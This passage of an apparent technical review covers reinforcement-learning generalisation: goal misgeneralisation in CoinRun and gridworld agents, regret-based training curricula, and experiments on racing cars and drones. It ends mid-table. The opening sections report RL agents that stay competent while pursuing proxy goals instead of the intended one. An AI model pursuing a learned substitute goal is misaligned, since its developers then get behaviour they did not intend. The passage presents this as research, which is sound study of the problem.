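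A third agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

### Lost skill or wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues use the term capability generalisation failure for cases where an agent stops acting competently, such as a racing agent that spins off at the first corner of a new track. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. For example, a racing agent might drive fast and cleanly down an old route, past a diversion sign.

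In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully. It kept doing so although it could see the penalties it was collecting, and it earned less than it would have by standing still.

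Goal misgeneralisation can also follow from training episodes that are too short. Shah and colleagues trained another agent that collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, but an agent trained on 100-step episodes did not.

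Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell the two failures apart. It compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The test compares two probabilities of the agent's path. The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals. The second is its probability if the agent is following some fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what it observes, averaged over possible rules. Both averages are weighted by $\eta$, the prior plausibility of each goal or rule. If the reward is low and the first probability is higher than the second, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

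In a simple gridworld, the measure gave paths to the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and gave the paths of an agent that had lost its way a probability of 0.067. The experimenters constructed these paths to represent the two failures, so the test shows only that the measure works in clear cases. Computing the measure quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

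An agent's behaviour often doesn't show which goal it has learned. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that has learned to move right looks the same as one that has learned to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The value network, however, gave the highest value to positions at the wall. The policy and value networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the agent may not have been pursuing a single goal.

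When an agent stands still, like the one in Amidar, it is harder to tell whether it has lost a skill or has the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues count an agent as capable of a task if it needs little further training to perform well, compared with learning from scratch. By that standard, telling the two apart may require retraining the agent as well as watching it.

Erratic behaviour can also have more than one cause in agents that plan by generating future states to aim for. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most such agents pursued these targets even when they were impossible to reach. An agent pursuing an impossible target can appear to lack skill when the fault is in the target. Adding a component that rejected impossible targets significantly improved performance.

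An experimenter can read the rules of some policies directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a decision-tree policy on a gridworld where the goal and the lava never move. The tree showed that the policy had solved that one layout without learning the general task, and the experimenters then moved the goal and the lava to test this. Most of the work described here uses neural networks, which cannot be read this way.

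### Training against goal misgeneralisation

Training with 2 per cent of varied levels succeeded, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary training does not guarantee success when such levels are rare. Suppose a mouse earns a return between 0 and 1 for reaching cheese, which is in the corner in 99 per cent of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of the other levels, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best may therefore produce that policy, which fails completely if the cheese is always elsewhere after deployment.

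The alternative is to minimise the largest regret over all levels $\theta$:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi, \theta)$$

where $G(\pi, \theta)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere. Any policy within 0.01 of this minimum then loses at most 0.01 in every level, however rare that level was in training. The guarantee requires that the developer can train the agent in the rare levels and that the reward is correct there.

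Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three gridworlds: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of the keys-and-chests game. They varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the substitute. With domain randomisation, the agent pursued the wrong goal in the corner and chest games until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the dish game, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. The share needed therefore varies between games, and the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is not enough for all of them.

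They compared this with two curricula that give the agent more practice on levels where its estimated regret is high. In the corner game, both prevented the failure at a share of 1 per cent. The stronger curriculum, ACCEL, also edits existing levels to make new ones. When given the exact best return for each level, ACCEL performed well in all three games at every share above zero that they tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. With no such levels, it could succeed only if its edits could create them.

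When the best possible return is not known exactly, the curriculum has to estimate regret from the highest return the agent has achieved in a level. In the chest game, this made ACCEL do worse than domain randomisation. High returns were hard to achieve by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates were unreliable in the levels the agent needed to practise.

When a feature is hidden, like Jiang and colleagues' black ice, the developer also has to correct for the change in how often it appears in training. The cheese needs no such correction because the mouse can see it, so extra practice with cheese in unusual places does not change the best route in any level.

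## Racing experiments on how training tracks are chosen

A track generator can produce far more racetracks than an agent has time to practise on, so a developer must choose which to use. The simplest choice is a single fixed track, but an agent that Fuchs and colleagues trained this way got stuck in a hairpin on its second track. The main alternatives are to draw tracks at random, repeat tracks where the agent still has much to learn, and train a second agent to build tracks for the first.

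### How each method picks a track

Random generation, a form of domain randomisation, creates a new track before each episode, regardless of how well the agent is driving. The agent therefore practises each kind of track as often as the generator produces it.

Prioritised level replay, or PLR, also draws random tracks but keeps a buffer of those with the highest scores, where the score estimates how much the agent could still improve. Before each episode, PLR either draws a new track or replays one from the buffer. It then scores the track again and decides whether to keep it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, give the probability of replaying a particular track as

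$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)P_S + \rho P_C$$

Here $P_S$ is higher for tracks with higher scores, and $P_C$ is higher for tracks the agent has not driven for a long time, whose scores may be out of date. In the car-racing experiments, $\rho$ was 0.7, so the time since the last visit had more weight than the score.

The ideal score would be regret, but that requires knowing the best possible return on every track. PLR can instead use the errors of the agent's value network. Let $\delta_k$ be the amount by which step $k$ turned out better than the network predicted. The estimate, called positive value loss, is

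$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\ 0\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a second number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later errors. For example, take an episode of three steps with errors of 2, −5 and 4, and let $\gamma\lambda$ be 0.9. The inner sums are 0.74, −1.4 and 4. The negative one counts as zero, so the score is about 1.6. A high score means that the agent often did better than its value network expected, which suggests that it is still learning. Another estimate subtracts the network's prediction from the highest return the agent has achieved on the track so far.

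PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, trains a track builder, called the teacher, and two drivers. The protagonist is the driver the developer wants to use, and the antagonist provides a comparison. In each round, the teacher builds a track $\theta$, both drivers attempt it and learn from their own returns, and the teacher receives the difference as its reward:

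$$\mathrm{Regret}(\theta) = V^{\theta}(\pi_A) - V^{\theta}(\pi_P)$$

The two terms are the returns of the antagonist and the protagonist. The teacher gets no reward for an impossible track, because both drivers fail on it. Its reward is highest for a track that the antagonist can drive and the protagonist cannot. If training reaches an equilibrium, where none of the three agents can gain by changing its policy alone, the protagonist's largest regret on any track is as small as possible.

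### Formula One circuits

Jiang and colleagues compared these methods in CarRacing, a simulator in which the agent sees the car and the nearby road from above and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. The simulator divides 1,000 points among the sections of a track. The agent earns a section's points when it first reaches that section, and loses 0.1 points per time step. The training tracks were closed Bézier curves, smooth loops whose shape depends on 12 control points.

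The test tracks were replicas of 20 Formula One circuits, including Monza, Silverstone and Monaco. Their shapes are too complex to define with 12 control points, so the generator could not have produced them. Each method had 10 training runs of 5 million steps, and each resulting agent made 10 attempts at every circuit.

| How the training tracks were chosen | Average score on 20 circuits |
|---|---|
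| PAIRED | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 293 |
| Random generation | 341 |
| PLR | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 534 |

Robust PLR updates the policy only on replayed tracks. REPAIRED applies the same rule to PAIRED, so its teacher builds tracks but the drivers learn only when those tracks are replayed.

Robust PLR's average score was the highest, or within the margin of error of the highest, on every circuit. It also beat an earlier agent with a more elaborate network, which scored 477 after 8.2 billion training steps, though that score comes from a single trained model. Jiang and colleagues chose some settings using three of the 20 test circuits, but this cannot explain the result, because the averages without those three are still about 525 for robust PLR and 340 for random generation.

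None of these agents mastered the circuits. A car that reaches every section within the time limit loses at most 250 points to the time penalty, so it scores at least 750. Robust PLR's agents averaged 534, so they often failed to complete a lap.

### Why half the updates gave a better driver

In these experiments, PLR replayed an old track half the time and drew a new one otherwise. Ordinary PLR updated the policy after both. Robust PLR used the driving on new tracks only to score them, so it made half as many updates from the same amount of driving. It performed better than ordinary PLR, and the difference was statistically significant.

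Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary PLR pursues two objectives at once. The replayed tracks push the policy towards a small worst-case regret, while the random tracks push it towards a high average score on whatever the generator usually produces. They prove that, at equilibrium, the policy's largest regret can exceed the best achievable value by no more than

$$2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

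where $p$ is the share of training on replayed tracks, and $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. When $p$ is 0.5, this equals the full range of returns and guarantees nothing. When $p$ is 1, as in robust PLR, the extra regret disappears.

The proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, and it assumes that regret is known exactly rather than estimated. The result may also have a simpler explanation. Random Bézier tracks have few sharp turns, while the tracks that PLR replays look more like circuits designed by people. By learning only from replays, the agent may have spent more of its training on the sharp turns that appear in the test.

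The Formula One scores fit both explanations. Robust PLR's worst attempt on each circuit also tended to be better, as the theory would suggest, but a generally better driver would also have better worst attempts. The benefit carried over to a maze task, where ordinary PLR had an average return of 0.5 and robust PLR 0.6 after the same number of steps. Robust PLR reached 0.7 when it trained long enough to make as many updates as ordinary PLR.

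### Why PAIRED failed, and how to stabilise it

PAIRED's guarantee applies only at equilibrium, and its training went badly in CarRacing. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that the teacher discovered tracks early on that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. The protagonist never caught up, so the teacher could earn its reward with simple tracks, and track complexity fell sharply after about 2 million steps. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily.

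The teacher is also hard to train. It receives one reward after placing all the control points, which tells it little about which point mattered, and the two drivers keep changing as it learns. In mazes, it often settled on a few designs before exploring the alternatives.

Mediratta and colleagues gave PAIRED's teacher and both drivers a bonus for keeping their choices varied. They also penalised differences between the two drivers' action probabilities, so that each driver partly imitated the other. The protagonist could then learn from a driver that already knew how to handle the track. With both changes, PAIRED produced more complex tracks and clearly beat robust PLR on the Formula One circuits in results averaged over 10 runs.

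This shows that a learned track builder can work, but the best version varied between tasks. In mazes with up to 25 blocks, PAIRED did best when only the protagonist imitated the other agent, and it roughly matched robust PLR. When the number of blocks varied from 0 to 60, the bonus worked best without imitation.

### Adding variety to the score

A buffer of high-regret tracks can contain many that pose the same challenge. In *Generalization through Diversity*, Li, Varakantham and Li (2023) point out that if two such tracks are very similar, practising on one makes the other largely redundant. Their method, DIPLR, compares the current agent's states and actions on each track. It measures how far one set would have to move to match the other, and favours tracks that are far from their nearest neighbour in the buffer. Comparing tracks by their control points would miss differences in how the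 agent drives them.

However, DIPLR compares a track only with others in the buffer, so it can treat a situation as new even if the agent practised it thoroughly on a track that has since left. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, instead compare each track with a record of the agent's recent training experience. Their method, CENIE, fits a probability distribution $p$ to the recorded pairs of states and actions. If $X$ is the set of pairs from an attempt at a track, the track's novelty is

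$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\log p(x)$$

A track scores high on novelty when it puts the agent in situations that were rare in its recent training. CENIE combines novelty with estimated regret to decide which tracks to replay. Teoh and colleagues trained each method five times for about 5.5 million steps and tested it 50 times on every circuit.

| How the training tracks were chosen | Average score on 20 circuits |
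|---|---|
| Hardest tracks for the agent | 99 |
| PAIRED, without the later changes | 105 |
| Random generation | 214 |
| Robust PLR | 392 |
| CENIE's novelty score only | 465 |
| DIPLR | 499 |
| CENIE's novelty score and regret | 553 |

Choosing the hardest tracks did worst, probably because it rewards the teacher for making tracks impossible. Choosing tracks by novelty alone worked better than using estimated regret alone, so variety appears to matter at least as much as estimated regret in this simulator. The two criteria also overlap, since adding novelty left the total estimated regret in the buffer about the same or slightly higher, perhaps because value estimates are less accurate in unfamiliar situations.

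The lead of 54 points over DIPLR is less certain, since the reported margins of error are 20 and 32 points. Scores are also hard to compare between the two experiments, because robust PLR scored 534 in Jiang and colleagues' experiment and 392 in this one, a difference almost as large as the 161 points that novelty added. Random generation, robust PLR and the original PAIRED ranked in the same order in both.

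### A learned curriculum for drones

In *Environment as Policy*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) train one agent to race a drone and a second, the environment policy, to modify existing tracks. One hundred simulated tracks begin as the same oval with eight gates. After every 100 updates of the racing policy, the environment policy moves the gates on each track. It receives the position and angle of every gate and how far from its centre the drone passed. It can shift a gate by up to 1 metre along each horizontal axis and 0.2 metres vertically, and turn it by up to 6 degrees. The changes accumulate, so the tracks gradually become more varied and difficult.

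PAIRED needs a second driver to estimate regret, but the environment policy only needs a ranking. Wang and colleagues rank the 100 tracks by how many gates the drone passes, with higher ranks for worse performance. The environment policy's reward for a track is

$$r = \begin{cases} R \cdot \dfrac{\text{rank}}{50} & \text{if rank} < 50 \\[4pt] R & \text{if } 50 \le \text{rank} \le 90 \\[4pt] R \cdot \dfrac{100-\text{rank}}{10} & \text{if rank} > 90 \end{cases}$$

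where $R$ is a fixed positive number. A track at rank 70 earns the full reward, while tracks at ranks 25 and 95 earn half. The environment policy therefore learns to make tracks that are harder than most but not the hardest.

Because a ranking measures only relative difficulty, tracks in the middle of it would still receive the full reward even if every track became impossible. Some tracks did become impossible during training, so Wang and colleagues reset a track to the original oval if the drone failed on it in three evaluations in a row.

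The racing policy was tested on six unseen tracks, three flat and three with gates at different heights. The table gives lap times in seconds, and a dash means the drone never completed the track. In all other cases, the drone completed it on every attempt.

| Test track | Specialist for that track | Oval only | Random changes | Particle filter | Learned curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 4.26 | – | 6.21 | 5.13 | 4.75 |
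| Kidney | 4.26 | – | 4.98 | – | 4.94 |
| Big S | 9.25 | – | – | – | 7.51 |
| 3D Figure 8 | 5.01 | – | – | 5.65 | 5.86 |
| 3D Big S | 10.19 | – | – | – | 9.76 |
| Twist | 7.44 | – | – | – | 10.20 |

The particle filter is an existing curriculum method that keeps a population of candidate environments and draws new ones from the more useful candidates. Like random changes, it produced a policy that could complete two of the six tracks. The learned curriculum was the only method whose policy could complete all six. On two tracks, that policy was faster than the specialist, which suggests that those specialists had not found the best route.

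The learned curriculum's policy also succeeded more often when two gates on the Figure 8 track moved at 0.6 metres per second, although it had never trained with moving gates. When the gates moved up to half a metre either way, its success rate was 100 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for random changes and 55 per cent for the particle filter. When they moved up to 1 metre, the other two always failed. The learned curriculum's policy still succeeded every time at 2 metres, but its success rate fell to 31 per cent when the gates moved at 0.75 metres per second.

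These results are strong evidence that training on one oval is not enough for an agent to generalise, but weaker evidence about how the curricula rank. There are only six static test tracks, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs, so a method's failure on four tracks could partly reflect one unlucky run.

### Random drone tracks with adaptive difficulty

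Earlier work had much more success with random tracks. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Steinweg and colleagues, 2021) uses a generator that places each gate at a random position and angle relative to the one before. Training starts with almost straight tracks, and the generator allows sharper turns and larger changes in height as the drones crash less often. This is also a curriculum, but it controls only the range of difficulty and draws tracks at random within that range.

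Song and colleagues tested policies from three versions of training on 1,000 new tracks of full difficulty. Training on random tracks without adaptation led to 71 crashes. Adapting the difficulty reduced crashes to 47, and adding a reward for passing near the centre of each gate reduced them to 26, a success rate of 97.4 per cent. Each figure comes from one selected policy, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training.

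Even Song and colleagues' version without adaptation succeeded on about 93 per cent of tracks, while Wang and colleagues' random baseline completed only two of six. The test tracks can explain much of this difference. Song and colleagues tested on tracks from the generator used in training, while Wang and colleagues tested on six fixed layouts that differed greatly from their starting oval. The training tracks may also have differed. Wang and colleagues describe their random baseline as using Song and colleagues' configuration, but it made random changes to an oval, which may not produce the same tracks as placing each gate from scratch.

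Song and colleagues also found that training on a fixed track can hide the fact that a policy sees too little of the track ahead. On one such track, a policy that could see only the next gate had a lap time of 8.20 seconds, almost the same as the 8.14 seconds of a policy that could see the next two, because it could memorise where the second gate was. When training and testing used randomly displaced gates, the one-gate policy crashed on 23 per cent of test tracks and the two-gate policy on 2.5 per cent.

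The reward for staying near the centre made the drone more cautious and slightly slower. In another test with displaced gates, it increased the average safety margin from 0.67 to 0.95 metres and reduced crashes from 2.5 to 0.8 per cent. The lap time on the original track rose from 8.32 to 8.42 seconds.

### What chosen tracks do to the estimate of danger

The black-ice experiment showed that a curriculum can distort an agent's estimate of how common a hidden danger is. The same could happen with hairpins in CarRacing, because the image shows only the road near the car. An agent on a long straight may have to choose its speed before it can see what comes next.

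With the same payoffs as for the slippery corners, the agent should go fast if fewer than about 3.6 per cent of straights end in a hairpin. If the share is 2 per cent on the generator's tracks but 10 per cent in a replay buffer full of hard tracks, the agent learns to go slowly and scores 0.18 points less per straight on ordinary tracks than it would by going fast.

Robust PLR is especially prone to this problem because the agent never learns from the generator's ordinary mix of tracks. A curriculum can also make the opposite error, as it did when it made the black ice too rare.

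The Formula One scores don't show whether replay made the agents too cautious, because neither experiment's results include their speed before a blind corner. Any excess caution evidently lowered the scores by less than replay's other effects raised them. Real circuits may also have more sharp corners than random Bézier loops. If so, a buffer of difficult tracks would resemble the test circuits more closely than the generator's tracks as a whole do.

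To apply SAMPLR, the correction for black ice, to a hidden hairpin, a developer would have to redraw the road just beyond the agent's view. Weighting the updates would be simpler. If tracks with hairpins make up 5 per cent of the generator's output but 50 per cent of replays, the developer could multiply updates from those tracks by 0.1 and updates from other tracks by 1.9. This restores the original balance, but only if every kind of track still appears in the buffer.

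Weighting also gives up some of the curriculum's intended benefit. An example in Jiang and colleagues' proof shows that a policy with the smallest worst-case regret can have a very poor average return. To put illustrative numbers on that example, suppose that 2 tracks in 100 are unusual, and that the best possible return is 100 on an unusual track and 26 on an ordinary one. One policy earns 50 on average on each unusual track and nothing on the others, while a second earns 26 on every track. The first policy's largest regret is 50 and the second's is 74, so minimising the largest regret favours the first. But the first policy's average return over all 100 tracks is only 1, compared with 26 for the second.

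### The case for plain random generation

Random generation avoids this distortion because the developer sets how often each kind of track appears. A realistic mix of tracks can therefore give the agent a realistic estimate of danger. The method also has no second agent whose training can fail, and it beat both PAIRED and REPAIRED in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. It was also faster in their maze experiments, where 250 million steps took about 40 hours, compared with about 100 for PLR and 160 for PAIRED.

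A better generator can also remove much of the need for a curriculum. With up to 25 blocks per maze, replay produced better agents than random generation. When Jiang and colleagues allowed up to 50, random mazes were complex enough that agents trained on them solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million steps, and PAIRED did worse than random generation. Replay can only select from the tracks that the generator produces. To improve their spline-based generator, Green and colleagues tuned it to produce tracks that resemble human designs.

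With the Bézier generator, though, Robust PLR beat plain random generation by 193 points in one Formula One experiment and 178 in the other. Neither experiment included a random generator tuned to produce sharper corners, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adapting to the agent and how much from harder tracks.

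## Racing experiments on the speed cost of generalisation

An agent that can race on many tracks may be slower on each than a specialist trained only on that track. The calculation with hidden speed limits suggests that the difference in speed should be small if the agent can see how the tracks differ, because a single policy can then act differently on each. But racing agents usually see only a short stretch ahead, and a specialist can memorise the rest of its track.

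Early tests of transfer between tracks mainly measured whether an agent could finish. *Learn-to-Race* (2021) introduced a driving simulator with three tracks modelled on real circuits: Thruxton and Anglesey National in the United Kingdom, and the North Road track at Las Vegas Motor Speedway. In the second stage of a competition based on it, entrants developed their agents on the two British tracks, and the organisers tested them on the Las Vegas track. According to *Solving Learn-to-Race Autonomous Racing Challenge by Planning in Latent Space* (2022), the main criterion was how much of the track the agent completed, and time came second.

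A ranking of that kind doesn't show how much speed an agent gives up in order to finish. Measuring that requires comparing the agent with a specialist that races the same vehicle on the same track. Green and colleagues did this for racing drones. They trained a generalist and a set of specialists, and also tested the generalist that Wang and colleagues had trained with a learned curriculum.

### Why specialists crash

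A specialist in these experiments observes its orientation, velocity, rotation rate and last command. It also receives the positions of the four corners of the next gate, and the offset from that gate to the one after it. It does not receive its position in the room, so it can work out its place on the track only from the gates.

Green and colleagues took a policy trained on a figure-of-eight track and added one gate on the path it already flew. The drone passed through the extra gate, became unstable and crashed. In a second test, they ran a policy trained on the Big S track on the Kidney track. At the first gate, the drone turned right, as it had to on Big S, although Kidney goes the other way, and it crashed.

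Their explanation is that a specialist finds one sequence of states and actions that earns a high reward and then overfits to it. In effect, it follows a fixed trajectory without having been given one.

The extra gate is weaker evidence for this than it appears. It does not change the best route, but it gives the network gate positions with a spacing that never occurs on the training track. The crash therefore shows that the policy could not ignore an irrelevant gate, but a policy that had learned a general rule for flying through gates from a narrow range of spacings might crash in the same way.

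The wrong turn is harder to explain without some memorisation, because the policy was given the position of the next gate and still turned away from it. But this evidence comes from one policy on one pair of tracks. Moving the gates from the Big S layout to the Kidney layout in small steps would show how far the specialist's skill extends. Testing the generalist with the redundant gate would show whether broader training removes that problem too.

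Green and colleagues also mapped the value network's output at different positions around the first gate of a track called Split S. High values form a single narrow corridor in the specialist's map and a broad region leading through the gate in the generalist's.

The narrow corridor fits the idea of a memorised path, but it could appear either because the specialist fails from positions outside it or because the value network had no training data there. The value network also doesn't fly the drone, and it may have learned something different from the policy, as happened in the CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues. Starting the specialist from many positions outside the corridor would test more directly whether it fails there.

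Training a specialist on one track after another does not produce a generalist either. A single agent trained on four tracks in turn, for 125 million steps each, learned every track. But its success on each one fell to zero as soon as training moved to the next and never recovered, a failure researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

### Training on many tracks at once

To keep the policy from forgetting, Green and colleagues ran 96 simulated environments in parallel, each with its own track, and used the experience from all of them in every update.

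Their generator fits a smooth closed curve, a B-spline, to random points in three-dimensional space, then places gates at equal distances along it, each facing the direction of travel. If two gates are too close together or a gate is too near the edge of the space, the generator starts again. The curve is therefore a smooth path through all the gates, although usually not the fastest one. Limits on curvature and spacing make it likely that a drone can fly this path.

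The system replaces a track when the reward on it stops changing. A fixed reward threshold would not work, because the scale of the reward differs between tracks. One version of the method instead takes the rewards from the last 600 updates on a track and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, between reward and time. This is 1 if the reward rose at every update, −1 if it always fell, and near 0 if there was no trend. The probability of replacing the track at the next update is

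$$p_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{1 + 1000\rho^2}$$

When $\rho$ is 0, the system replaces the track immediately. The probability of replacement is about 9 per cent when $\rho$ is 0.1 and 0.4 per cent when it is 0.5. A second version uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a trend from noisy data, to calculate the probability that the reward curve is nearly flat.

A flat reward can mean that the drone has mastered a track or that it is making no progress, so the rule removes impossible tracks, which a curriculum based only on difficulty might keep. The rule could also remove a difficult track just before the drone would have learned it.

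Finally, training uses weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that also helped in CoinRun, where it was called L2 regularisation. The run takes 500 million steps, or about two hours on one graphics card, and replaces about 3,000 tracks.

### What each part contributed

The table compares versions of the method by test score, which is again the average of one divided by the fastest lap time, with a failure counted as zero. Green and colleagues report the second and third results as percentage changes from the first, so the table shows scores calculated from those changes.

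| Version | Best score on unseen tracks |
|---|---|
| Same tracks throughout, no weight decay | 0.100 |
| Tracks replaced at random times, no weight decay | 0.097 |
| Tracks replaced when reward flattens, no weight decay | 0.111 |
| Full method | 0.165 |
| Full method, but with gates placed at random | 0.081 |
| Full method, with a memory added to the policy | 0.143 |

Replacing tracks when the reward flattened improved the score by about 10 per cent, and both versions of the rule worked equally well. Weight decay appears to have helped more, raising the score by about 49 per cent, from 0.111 to 0.165, if nothing else differed between those runs. The best strength was $10^{-5}$, while values of $10^{-4}$ or more reduced the score or made training unstable.

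It is also unclear how much the flatness test contributes. With 3,000 replacements across 96 environments, a track stayed in use for about 650 updates on average, barely more than the 600 used to compute the correlation. Replacing every track on a fixed schedule might therefore work about as well.

Agents trained on tracks from the spline generator scored twice as high as agents trained on tracks with randomly placed gates, but the test favoured them because the same generator built 31 of the 40 test tracks. Random placement also produces tracks that no drone can fly. Separate scores for the nine human-designed tracks would show how much of the advantage carries over to tracks the generator did not build.

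Memory lowered the score by 13 per cent, mainly because the drone crashed more often. Green and colleagues suggest that the observation already contains almost everything the policy needs. Successful laps took about as long with memory as without it, although a drone with memory could in principle learn the layout on its first lap and fly the later ones faster. Packer and colleagues found a similar result, and their networks with memory were also harder to train.

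### Success on unseen tracks

Each policy attempted each of the 40 tracks 25 times, from slightly different starting positions. The generalist succeeded in 69.8 per cent of attempts, Wang and colleagues' policy in 2.4 per cent, and the specialists in 0.0 per cent.

Green and colleagues describe their method as 7.4 times better at generalising than the earlier one. That figure is the ratio of the two test scores, 0.165 and 0.022, whereas the ratio of the success rates is 29. A policy that finishes more often and flies faster should lead by more on the combined score than on success alone, so the two measures must count attempts differently. The scores may be averages over successful attempts, in which case a track that a policy completes once in 25 attempts could count as much as one it always completes.

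The figure of 2.4 per cent is also surprisingly low. In the earlier experiments, the same method completed all six of its test tracks on every attempt, and three of those tracks reappear in the new test. Completing only those three of the 40 tracks would give a success rate of 7.5 per cent. The varied starting positions may have made the earlier policy unreliable even on tracks it could complete.

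A version of the new generalist that receives camera images and its own orientation, velocity and rotation rate succeeded in 60.8 per cent of attempts. Its test score was 0.052, less than a third of the 0.165 for the version that receives exact gate positions. The two versions have similar success rates, so most of the difference must come from speed. The camera version's successful laps probably took two to three times as long as the other version's.

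### How much slower the generalist is

Green and colleagues compared lap times on four human-designed tracks that the generalist had not trained on. Each specialist had trained on the track it was timed on. All times are in seconds.

| Track | Specialist, simulated | Generalist, simulated | Extra time for the generalist | Earlier generalist, simulated | New generalist, real flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
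| Figure 8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 15% | 4.75 | 3.27 |
| Big S | 4.10 | 4.51 | 10% | 7.51 | 4.63 |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 37% | 4.94 | 3.51 |
| Split S | 4.70 | 5.14 | 9% | Crashed | 5.28 |

The published slowdown of 14.52 per cent is the generalist's extra time as a share of its lap time. A slowdown relative to a specialist is usually given as a share of the specialist's time. On Kidney, for example, the difference of 0.86 seconds is 27 per cent of the generalist's time but 37 per cent of the specialist's. Measured against the specialists' times, the average slowdown is about 18 per cent over the four tracks and about 12 per cent without Kidney.

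Even 18 per cent may understate the generalist's loss of speed, because the specialists could have been faster. When Green and colleagues trained the generalist for up to 100 million further steps on one track, it reached lower lap times than a specialist trained from scratch, with only 23 per cent as many updates. General training is therefore a good start for a specialist, and these fine-tuned policies would be the fairest baseline for measuring the loss of speed.

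In real flights, the generalist completed all four tracks on every attempt, with six laps on each. Motion-capture cameras measured the drone's position, and a workstation ran the policy and sent it commands. Lap times averaged 6.6 per cent longer than in simulation. The comparison includes no real flights by the specialists, so it does not show whether the speed cost is the same outside the simulator.

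Comparing the generalist with conventional control does not depend on how good the specialists are. Model predictive contouring control repeatedly calculates the best path over the next short stretch of track, and engineers tune it for each track. The generalist completed Split S in 5.42 seconds. With the same simulated drone, one such controller took 5.67 seconds and its successor took 5.38.

### Is there a trade-off?

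Green and colleagues argue that their results count against a strict trade-off between speed and generalisation. Their generalist succeeds on more tracks than the earlier one, and its lap times are 37.73 per cent shorter on the three tracks that both complete.

This shows that the earlier generalist was worse than it had to be in both respects. The results suggest that better training can recover much of the speed lost to generalisation, though the new generalist is still slower than the specialist on all four tracks.

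Even the comparison between the two generalists is uncertain, because the drones may not have been equally powerful. Wang and colleagues' specialist took 9.25 seconds on Big S, while the newer study's specialist took 4.10. A different layout is unlikely to explain the gap, because the newer study uses the same simulator and takes its four tracks from the earlier one. The newer specialists were also about 1.7 times as fast on Figure 8 and 1.8 times as fast on Kidney, which suggests that the drone's settings or the training differed.

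One known setting is the 6-newton thrust limit that Green and colleagues put on the earlier policy to help it generalise. They give no matching figure for their own policies. The earlier generalist's lap times are identical to a thousandth of a second in the two studies, so they probably come from the original experiment. Some of the 37.73 per cent could therefore be due to a more powerful drone.

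Comparing each generalist with specialists from its own study avoids this problem and changes the result. By this measure, the new method loses more speed than the old one. The earlier generalist was 11 per cent slower than its specialist on Figure 8, 16 per cent slower on Kidney and 19 per cent faster on Big S. The new one is 15, 37 and 10 per cent slower on the same tracks. But the earlier Big S specialist lost to a generalist on its own track, which means it was not trained well, so the earlier figures probably understate the slowdown. Neither study can show how large the slowdown would be for the best possible policies, and both cover only a few tracks.

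### Scale cars and a controller that fades out

Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, found a much smaller loss on new tracks with cars a tenth of normal size. In standard residual policy learning, a conventional controller drives the car and a neural network learns to correct its commands. Their version removes the controller during training. The centre of the distribution from which the car's action is drawn is

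$$\mu = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_B + f$$

where $\mu_B$ is the controller's command, $f$ is the network's output, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first quarter of training. At first the car can already drive, so the network learns from useful laps instead of constant crashes. By the end, the network drives alone.

The Stanley controller follows a racing line calculated in advance, so it needs the car's position on a map. The finished network needs only a laser scan of the walls, the car's speed and rotation rate, and its last command. TC-Driver, an earlier agent for these cars, is given a planned trajectory and still needs the car's position during the race.

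The agents trained on 15 generated tracks. The test used five more generated tracks and a map of a real track in Munich. The times below are averages in seconds for five laps, with a 5-second penalty for each crash.

| Driver | Training tracks | Unseen tracks | Crashes per lap on unseen tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley controller | 53.85 | 53.67 | 0.00 |
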